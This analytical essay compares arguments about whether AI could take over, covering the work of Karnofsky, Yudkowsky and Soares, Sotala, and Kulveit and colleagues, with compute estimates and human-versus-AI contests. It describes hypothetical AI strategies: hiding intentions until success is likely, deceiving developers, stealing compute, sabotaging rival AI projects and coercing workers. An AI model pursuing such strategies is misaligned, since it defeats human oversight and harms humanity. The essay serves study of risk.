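Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without any superpowers. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

Karnofsky starts from an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person could do remotely by computer. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running a copy of it, so he estimates that its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies earn money, use it to rent more computers, and find ways to use computing power more efficiently, so they soon number in the billions. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate against humans. They also acquire property and servers that people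 can't shut down.

In Karnofsky's argument, each AI copy only needs to be about as good as a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader, so no copy has to meet the individual standard. The copies together have to rival humanity, so their numbers bring them close to the civilization standard. Numbers may not give the AIs every ability they need, though. Bostrom suggests that a very large collection of human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower but lack the strategizing one, in which case it could produce more than humanity but still fail to out-plan it.

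The initial AI population would also be too small. Karnofsky puts it at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Under the output model in the previous section, a group one-tenth the size of another produces one-tenth as much at a power of 1 and about a third as much at a power of 0.5. The AIs would need to multiply, or many people would have to stay out of the conflict.

The AIs would also need a safe base, because if everyone realised what they were planning, people could attack or shut down the few places that housed most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to behave well until they see a real chance of success, as a population often does before a revolution. In the meantime they might recruit human allies, deceive the companies that run them, or use military equipment that people had already given them control of. A base might survive even if it were discovered,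 provided that attacking it seemed too risky or destructive, which is how many small countries stay safe today. During this stage the AIs' opponents are a few companies and the authorities, and they face the combined forces of the world only after they have grown stronger.

One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate, because what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. But this comparison counts every AI as an opponent of humans. If there were one AI for every person and half of the AIs stayed loyal, humans and loyal AIs together would outnumber the rebels three to one. Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on AIs from different developers joining forces, which he assumes rather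 than shows.

He thinks building fewer AIs wouldn't necessarily be safer. If people moved slowly, one escaped AI could make many copies of itself with little competition for server space.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on borrowed infrastructure

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI could take over the world without first becoming something like a civilization. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human would need an army, an economy and a great many followers, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could be dramatically more capable than any person, so counting copies of it as if they were people may be misleading.

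If AIs did need large numbers to take over, Yudkowsky and Soares expect little time to pass between AIs becoming smart enough to do it with a million copies and a million copies running, because copying a trained AI is so quick. Getting a computer to do something at all is usually the hard part, and doing it quickly and on a huge scale follows soon afterwards. For example, only the most powerful computers could once recognise speech or draw three-dimensional scenes in real time, but that lasted just a few years.

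This reasoning is persuasive about numbers, but it leaves open how smart the AIs would have to be, because even a million copies of an AI might be too weak to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about physical infrastructure. An AI wouldn't need to build factories from nothing, because it could take control of computers, robots and industrial machines people had already made. It could use them to build better ones until it no longer needed ours. They add that humans started out naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilization, so a superintelligence that began with modern industry should find it much easier.

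The AI in this argument needs to plan and engineer roughly as well as all of human civilization, because it has to take over and rebuild an industrial economy that other people own. It doesn't need to start with a civilization's possessions. The comparison with early humans makes the task seem easier than it is, because they had tens of thousands of years and nobody could switch them off. An AI would depend on infrastructure controlled by the people it was trying to displace. Hacking into a factory doesn't give it control of the technicians who repair the machines, and a power company that discovered the intrusion could disconnect the site. The argument works only if human infrastructure stays available until the AI can replace it. That's plausible if the AI remains hidden or works extremely fast, but much less plausible if people are openly fighting it.

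### Sotala's smaller advantages

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala argues that an AI might not need to be superintelligent to take over. He explains that superintelligence matters in these discussions because it is assumed to include whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI that had those abilities but was mediocre at everything else would be just as dangerous. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. In the chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he writes that they could appear at any stage between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

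The opponent in this argument is whoever defends the field in question. How dangerous an AI's cyberwarfare ability is depends on the world's cyberdefences, so the relevant standard may be a few expert teams. It may also be far lower, since Sotala notes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence.

He also lowers how superior an AI must be before it acts. Below Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage he adds a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI might act with only the smaller advantage if waiting were riskier. Suppose it had a 5% chance of success today but expected a stronger rival to reduce that to 2% within a year. It would do better to try now, although it would probably fail. Other AIs might want only enough independence to protect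 themselves from more powerful AIs, rather than to take over the world.

An AI might not have to escape. Its creators could release it for profit, out of conviction, in desperation or because they thought it was safe. It might also officially remain an adviser while nobody dared to ignore its advice. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the recommendations of a strategic AI, grows too powerful for society to restrain, and becomes the dominant power in the world, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages other AI projects. This AI has one of the richest companies in the world on its side, and its opponents are that company's competitors and regulators rather than humanity.

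Sotala makes a good case that an AI could cause a disaster without being superintelligent, but his argument is weaker as an account of takeover. Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of the world's population, and the Second World War killed several times as many people without ending human control. He links disaster to takeover by arguing that a catastrophe could leave institutions less able to plan and cooperate, so that another out-of-control AI does even more harm. But a catastrophe could also frighten governments into restricting AI, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. In his scenario about many desperate AIs, people eventually contain them.

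### Gradual disempowerment

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) described four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one, people would turn over more and more of the economy to AIs. Sotala pointed out that the routes could combine, since an AI that had gradually gained a lot of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the gradual route into a complete argument that assumes neither a sudden jump in ability nor a coordinated attempt to seize power. It first argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about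 70% of spending, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers.

AI would make companies and governments less dependent on people. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that didn't. People would have less influence as consumers as their wages fell. A strike would achieve little if machines could do the work. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it even harder to do without AI.

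An AI in this argument competes with the person who currently does a particular job, and it doesn't even have to be as good as that person. An AI accountant slightly worse than the average accountant could still replace most accountants if it cost a hundredth as much. AI systems as a group might eventually do nearly everything civilization does, without ever having outperformed civilization in a direct contest.

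Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a harsher one. In the milder one, people live comfortably on capital or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities. Either could be irreversible. Whether it would count as a takeover is less clear, because control might be spread among thousands of AI-run organisations that hadn't sought it. If a few human owners kept real command of those organisations, most people would be powerless but AI wouldn't be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they doubt that anyone could effectively oversee AI work that was so fast, extensive and complicated.

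People would have a long time to object, and for much of the process they would still vote, own property and staff the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues reply that resistance in one area would run into pressure from the others. Companies that profited from replacing workers would spend some of the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and the resulting policies would make them even richer. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't establish that resistance would fail in every major country throughout the period when it could still succeed.

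*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That progress may be hard to sustain, because mass unemployment could lead to unrest, or to a fall in consumer spending that left companies with less money for new AI systems. But a pause of several years wouldn't help much if companies resumed replacing people as soon as it ended.

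### Who would actually resist

In arguments about a sudden takeover, the opponent is usually humanity, or the AI is at least compared with humanity's total capabilities. But humanity has no single command, so an AI would face only the people who noticed what it was doing, agreed that it was dangerous and acted in time.

Suppose 5,000 specialists have the skills and access to stop an AI that is hiding on stolen servers. If a fifth of them see the evidence, half of those believe it, and half of the believers can act before the AI moves elsewhere, the AI faces 250 people. The figures are invented, but they show how an AI far below the civilization standard might still get through a critical stage. Beating 250 specialists working separately could be easier than meeting even the team standard, which assumes well-organised experts.

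People often fail to agree even when some of them know about a danger. Bostrom mentions that British codebreakers learned in 1941 of Germany's plans to invade the Soviet Union, and Britain warned the Soviet government. Stalin didn't believe the warning, partly because the British didn't disclose how they got the information. An AI company that detected a threat might face the same problem if it couldn't publish its evidence without revealing trade secrets. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* doubts that states would cooperate against superintelligent AI, since the United States wouldn't sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which are far less useful.

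The size of the opposition would also depend on what the AI did. It would have few opponents while it stayed hidden, but an open attack would give it many more, including people who had dismissed the danger. Karnofsky thinks an AI revolt could grow quickly because AIs would start fighting once they saw a chance to win together, and human resistance could grow quickly for the same reason.

People can also change the rules. In the same discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worries about an AI that trades shares so well that it acquires a significant part of the world's wealth. Another replies that the world would sooner close the stock markets, and that investors might then have to appear in person and sign on paper. This is a little glib, since closing the markets would be very costly, and people might delay until the AI had already spent the money on other things. But it does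 show that an AI could outperform everyone at trading and still not keep the wealth. Shares, bank balances and contracts have value only while people honour them, unlike weapons or a data centre with its own power supply and guards.

Humanity's lack of unity also protects it, because nobody can surrender on everyone's behalf. An AI that controlled the American government would still have to deal with nearly 200 others, some with nuclear weapons. People live on every continent, often in places with few computers, and have recovered from plagues and world wars. Karnofsky himself describes civilization as robust, noting that the great upheavals of the past century don't seem to have brought it close to collapse.

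In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. According to The Sociable's summary, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but it could still cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and allowed it to make decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to cause, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

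Extinction is difficult partly because a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, scattered across the world, and the AI would have to find them all. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*. He considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom, so he isn't inclined to exaggerate the risk from AI, but he and his colleagues still did not rule out extinction.

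Extinction is a much stricter test than takeover, though. Conquerors have often ruled countries without killing most of the inhabitants, and 800,000 scattered survivors would have little say over the future. None of the five arguments requires every human to die. RAND's findings therefore count strongly against predictions that AI could easily kill everyone, but much less strongly against predictions that it could take control. They do suggest that an AI that had taken control would face the difficulty of preventing any people who remained free from ever regrouping.

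### Keeping control after winning

A takeover, as defined here, is something humans can't reverse, so an AI would have to do more than win a conflict. An AI that defeated everyone who opposed it could still stop working because the electricity failed. It would also need to run power stations, produce replacement chips and repair its machines, without depending on people who would rather see it fail.

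Keeping an AI running currently takes a very large number of people. Data centres need engineers, spare parts and cooling, and their chips wear out or fail over the years. New chips come from factories that rely on specialised materials and equipment from several countries. For example, the machines that print the most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Dutch company, which has thousands of suppliers. An AI with excellent plans for a chip factory but nobody to build it would have only the chips it already had.

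This also limits the weapons it could sensibly use. Bostrom writes that even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, conquering the world through nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm. An AI would care about different harms, but destroying the power grid and killing the technicians would hurt it too. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to avoid this problem by using technology advanced enough to build its own infrastructure quickly. If such technology is impossible or takes decades to develop, the AI would find it much harder to turn a quick victory into lasting control.

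The most straightforward way for an AI to get a workforce would be to seize robots, if companies had already built enough of them to run mines, factories and power stations. Without robots, it would need people. It might pay them, threaten them, deceive them about whom they were working for, or offer them a privileged position. Human rulers rely on much the same methods, which often last for generations. But workers who know they are indispensable can bargain, strike or sabotage the equipment, and the AI would have to watch every person it depended on.

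Once nobody opposed the AI, it might need surprisingly little intelligence. Bostrom argues that a patient and careful power with no opponents could colonise much of the reachable universe even if it began with only the abilities and technology of present-day humanity, because it would have plenty of time to develop the rest. But present-day humanity includes billions of people who can do physical work, and an AI that had lost its human workforce and had few robots would start with much less. Keeping control would therefore depend more on the state of robotics and manufacturing at the time than on the AI's intelligence.

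Gradual disempowerment largely avoids this difficulty, because AI and robots would already have replaced people in power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and wouldn't have to learn to manage without us later. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst governments of the past needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Automation would remove that limit before anyone had lost control. Gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover aren't really alternatives, because the more jobs people hand over voluntarily, the less an AI would need to be able to do by itself to sustain a sudden takeover.

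| Argument | Whom the AI must beat | Standard implied | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: superpowers | The rest of civilization at research or production; rivals, targets and security experts at other tasks | Civilization, in at least one strategic task | An AI that outdoes its programmers will outdo everyone else before rivals catch up |
| Karnofsky: a population of human-level AIs | A few companies and authorities at first, then humanity | Parity with a skilled person for each copy; close to civilization for the whole population | AIs from different developers will join forces against humans |
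| Yudkowsky and Soares: rapid copying and borrowed infrastructure | Humanity, while its industry is still running | Civilization in planning and engineering, without a civilization's possessions | Human infrastructure will stay available until the AI can replace it |
| Sotala: crucial capabilities | The defenders in one field, or a company's competitors and regulators | Team in that field, sometimes lower | A catastrophe or limited advantage will lead to lasting control |
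| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | The person doing each job | Below individual | People will fail to stop the process while they still can |

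## How many copies of an AI could run

Arguments that AIs could outnumber people depend on dividing the available computing power by the amount one copy needs. For example, chips that do a million operations a second can run 500 copies of an AI that needs 2,000. People disagree enormously about both numbers. Some also count the copies running at one moment, while others count the human workers whose output or hours those copies would match.

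### Karnofsky's estimate

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies, from his 2022 post on Cold Takes, uses a framework from Ajeya Cotra's report on the computing power that human-level AI might need. He assumed that training the system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it.

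He compared copies with people one for one. But a copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. His 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers.

The calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 as a single system, trained in one enormous run. It also depends heavily on the computing power needed to run each copy, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of the report's central estimate. At the central estimate, the same hardware would run only 30 million copies. The length of training matters too, because 10^30 is the total for the whole run. Training in four months instead of a year would take three times as much hardware, enough to run nearly a billion copies at once under Karnofsky's assumption.

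No developer is known to have trained a model on that scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 operations. That is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's figure, and would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year if each needed as much computation as he assumed. His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it described an imagined system before ChatGPT existed, while later estimates could start from real models and the chips that run them.

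### Counting tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the hardware it already had. Epoch based the estimate on tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, each about three-quarters of a word long.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways, first from its hardware and then from its usage. OpenAI seemed to be running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power. Those chips could do about 10^25 useful operations a day, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that comes to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for software that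 uses OpenAI's models directly makes 20 trillion.

Mixing the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI thought this plausible because Google's models were reportedly handling about 35 trillion. This is a loose check because Google counted tokens "processed", which may include text its models only read.

To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which might be wrong, so Epoch AI also made an estimate using METR's measurements of how long software tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19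 trillion tokens would match the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

The two conversions differ because GPT-5 used somewhere between 3 and 33 times as many tokens on METR's tasks as a person would think in the same working time. An experienced programmer may spot a fault almost immediately, while a model writes pages of reasoning to find it. In translation, however, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person. No single conversion between human and machine thought fits every job, so Epoch AI combined the two and got a median of 7 million workers. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range, so the median is a very rough guide.

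An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times below its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large.) Karnofsky's lower figure for the computing power needed to run each worker would give about 1.2 million, which is within Epoch AI's interval.

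Epoch AI applies the 7 million figure only to tasks that AI can already do, because current systems fail at many others however much computing power they use. If one copy can't repair a turbine, a million copies can't either, unless they can divide the job into parts that each can manage.

Although 7 million copies would be a tiny workforce compared with the world economy, they could be a very large one for a single company or small field, on tasks they can do. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. All the leading AI developers together employ only about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. If the copies could do those people's whole jobs, they would produce 700 times as much as those people if the power in the earlier output model is 1, and about 26 times as much if it is 0.5.

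### Counting memory

Token counts are a poor guide to how heavily agents use chips. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from text they have already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing that text takes much less computation than processing it from scratch, but the chips have to hold it in memory.

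Memory also limits how many AI chips the industry can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, that memory could supply. They then multiply by the number of agents each GB300 can run at once. They count an agent as one continuous session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

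The number of agents per chip comes partly from tests of how many users a system can serve. NVIDIA describes one such test, AA-AgentPerf, which replays recorded programming sessions and counts how many agents the chips can run at once. Each agent must get its first token within a set time and the rest at a minimum speed. A chip can therefore run more agents if each is allowed to work more slowly.

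The chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable current models, according to the listing of the full study on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. Multiplying by 4.2 for continuous running gives the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, Li and Bye estimate 1.9 billion agents, equivalent to 8 billion workers. (Epoch AI's earlier 7 million needs no such multiplication, because it already compares a full day of tokens with an eight-hour human day.)

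The most capable agents would add between 3% and 14% to Karnofsky's figure of 5 billion people of working age. They would add 4% to 19% to the world's labour force, which is smaller, at around 3.7 billion, because many adults neither have a job nor want one. The DeepSeek agents would work more hours than everyone of working age combined, but they could do fewer kinds of work than the best models.

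These figures are closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Chips can sit unused for months before a data centre is ready for them, and Epoch AI notes in its data on chip shipments that some may never be installed. Companies also need chips for training and research. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing power serves paying customers, and at that share the best agents would match 28 to 140 million workers. Chips may also perform worse in practice than predicted. Epoch AI has a separate index of how many agent requests a chip can handle. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested a GB300 with the model Kimi K3, the chip handled about half the predicted amount.

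More copies could run if models became cheaper to use. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests of maths, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the cost of running agents falls at the same rate, the chips available in 2027 could run many more agents as capable as today's, though their owners might prefer to run fewer, better ones.

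### What an hour of AI work is worth

Counting hours assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does. If agents worked ten times as fast, 33 million of them, the low end of the range, would do the work of 1.4 billion people. If they worked at human speed but had to redo half of their work, they would match only 70 million people. Li and Bye say that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality varies, and their conversion doesn't account for speed or quality.

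AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about how AI might develop, puts much more weight on speed. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Those copies would do as many hours of thinking as 210 million full-time workers. They would be far more useful than that many people on a task that can't be divided, because each copy could finish a 40-hour week of connected thought in 48 minutes. Speed helps much less when the copies have to wait for something, such as a chemical reaction or a steel delivery.

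### How quickly a million copies would follow

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that soon after there is an AI that could take over with a million copies, a million copies will be running. They are probably right if the AI costs about as much to run as GPT-5. By Epoch AI's central estimate, OpenAI's hardware could already do the work of 7 million people in late 2025. Even if the true number was 400,000, it would have passed a million within eight months, because the company's computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

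Their case is weaker if the first AI able to do this is much more expensive to run. Suppose each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as GPT-5. The same hardware would then do the work of only 70,000 people, and at fourfold annual growth, that number would reach a million in about two years. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much, reaching a million would take about three and a half years. If costs fell 13-fold a year and spending stayed constant, those times would shorten to about one year and two years.

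Hardware may not keep improving as quickly as it has. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from one generation of Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's model, a GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, but *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* puts the gain from the next generation at only about 2.2 times.

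A gap of two years could matter a great deal to defenders, because a developer could study a few expensive copies before anyone could afford a million, and governments would have time to act if they recognised the danger. The argument from fast copying is much stronger if people don't realise what the AI can do, because they will then run more copies themselves.

Even if a million copies were running, they would not all be free to attempt a takeover. Most would be working for customers on a company's machines, where their operators could inspect or stop them. To run a million copies under its own control, an AI would need about 70,000 H100 equivalents, based on Epoch AI's median for OpenAI. That is nearly a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 1, one of xAI's huge data centres in Memphis. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, the AI might need as few as 1,600 or as many as 1.2 million. Stealing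 1,600 chips' worth of computing time from many companies might go unnoticed, but taking 70,000 would be much harder to hide, especially when chips are scarce. It might be easier for the AI to misuse the machines its developer already gives it.

### Who controls the chips

The number of AI copies that all the world's chips could run matters for a takeover only if those copies act together. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100 chips was in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of it.

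| Developer | Computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented from cloud companies |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's roughly 4 million in operation | Its parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Mostly its parent company |

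The remaining chips run smaller developers' models, open models, and systems that generate images or choose what people see on social media. OpenAI had about 10 to 15% of the world's operating chips. If one developer had that share of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, its best agents could work as many hours as roughly 14 to 105 million full-time workers.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). If an AI deceived everyone at its developer, another company could still switch off the machines it ran on. But renting spreads a model across several companies' data centres, so no single cloud company could stop every copy. A cloud company also might not know what a customer's agents were doing.

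Control of AI computing power may become more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the world's total and quadrupled their computing power each year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a deliberately naive illustration, and says that such growth would eventually require AI to transform the economy. Anthropic has kept up its pace so far, spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. Concentration would let one developer run more copies of its AI, but fewer companies would have to agree to shut them down.

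Control over new AI chips is already concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. A government that could restrict those four companies could therefore slow growth in the number of AI copies. It would have much less power over chips already sold, or over an open model that anyone can download.

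Export controls show that such restrictions can be evaded. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. That was roughly a third of China's AI computing power. At the ratio in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, those chips could do the work of nearly 10 million people, although the buyers would still need buildings and electricity for them.

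## Tests of AI against individual experts and expert teams

The most direct evidence of what work AI can do comes from contests against people. By 2026 AI systems had beaten some of the world's best programmers and debaters at short tasks with clear scores, but had done badly at open-ended research. How much each result means depends on who the human opponents were, how long they had, and whether they worked alone.

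### Mathematics and programming

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for people under 20. Contestants work alone and without computers on six problems, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI models had earned full marks on that year's problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 contestants also earned full marks, NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports. A year earlier, according to Dawn, Google's model had earned 35 of the 42 points, while five people earned all 42.

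The companies reported the 2026 scores themselves. Even if the scores are accurate, full marks only tie the AI with seven teenagers, and professional mathematicians can't enter. A contest in which some people get full marks also can't distinguish between the three standards, because a team of those students, or all of humanity, would have scored 100% too.

Six problems are also a very small sample. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes this point about the 2025 contest. The five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, and the sixth was much harder than any that a system had solved. A considerably weaker or stronger model might therefore have got the same score.

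Unsolved problems don't have this ceiling. Mathematicians had failed since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge, a mathematician, had proved it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof is correct, the pair solved a problem that everyone before them had failed to solve, which is close to the civilization standard on one problem. But one of the two was human, and we can't tell from a famous success how many other problems the AI failed to solve.

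The AtCoder World Tour Finals brings 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo each year. In its heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in that division in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI's system won it easily, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

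OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where programs have to compute exact answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the seven hours allowed and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system had no internet access and ran a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with extra software that let it use more computing power on each problem. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the problems were new and unusually hard, and two of them took the AI hours.

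This is about as clear a case of meeting the individual standard as a contest can provide, at least for a seven-hour task. Even a team that pooled all 12 finalists' solutions would have had at most three of the five problems, because none of them solved C or E. But the finalists were competing, and might have solved another problem by discussing it. If Dębiak's guess about the heuristic problem is right, an AI that beats people over two days could still lose to them over a week.

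### Persuasion

One of Bostrom's six superpowers is the ability to manipulate people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the milder ability to change someone's political opinion in a text chat. The team included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

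The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. The AI's advantage was 5.9 points over 19 professional canvassers and 5.6 points over 87 people selected through a tournament of 1,154. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

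Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of training with software that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had taken 95 seconds to send 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation and the restricted one about 12. Opinions moved further when a group of persuaders made more claims, and the total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate ones.

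A team might therefore close much of the gap. Five or six debaters typing at once could match the AI's word count, although they would have to fit their paragraphs together while the participant waited. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test teams, so their results meet only the individual standard, and only in writing. The AI's advantage may well be smaller in speech, because people can't follow 294 spoken words in a second.

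The last experiment involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political chats. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Fading would matter much more to an AI that needed lasting public support than to one that needed someone to hand over a password once. Unlike a volunteer deciding what to do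 with £1, a guard at a data centre would also have rules to follow and colleagues to consult.

### METR's time horizons

METR compares AI with people indirectly. It measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates how likely an AI is to complete tasks of each length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

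METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays contractors to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

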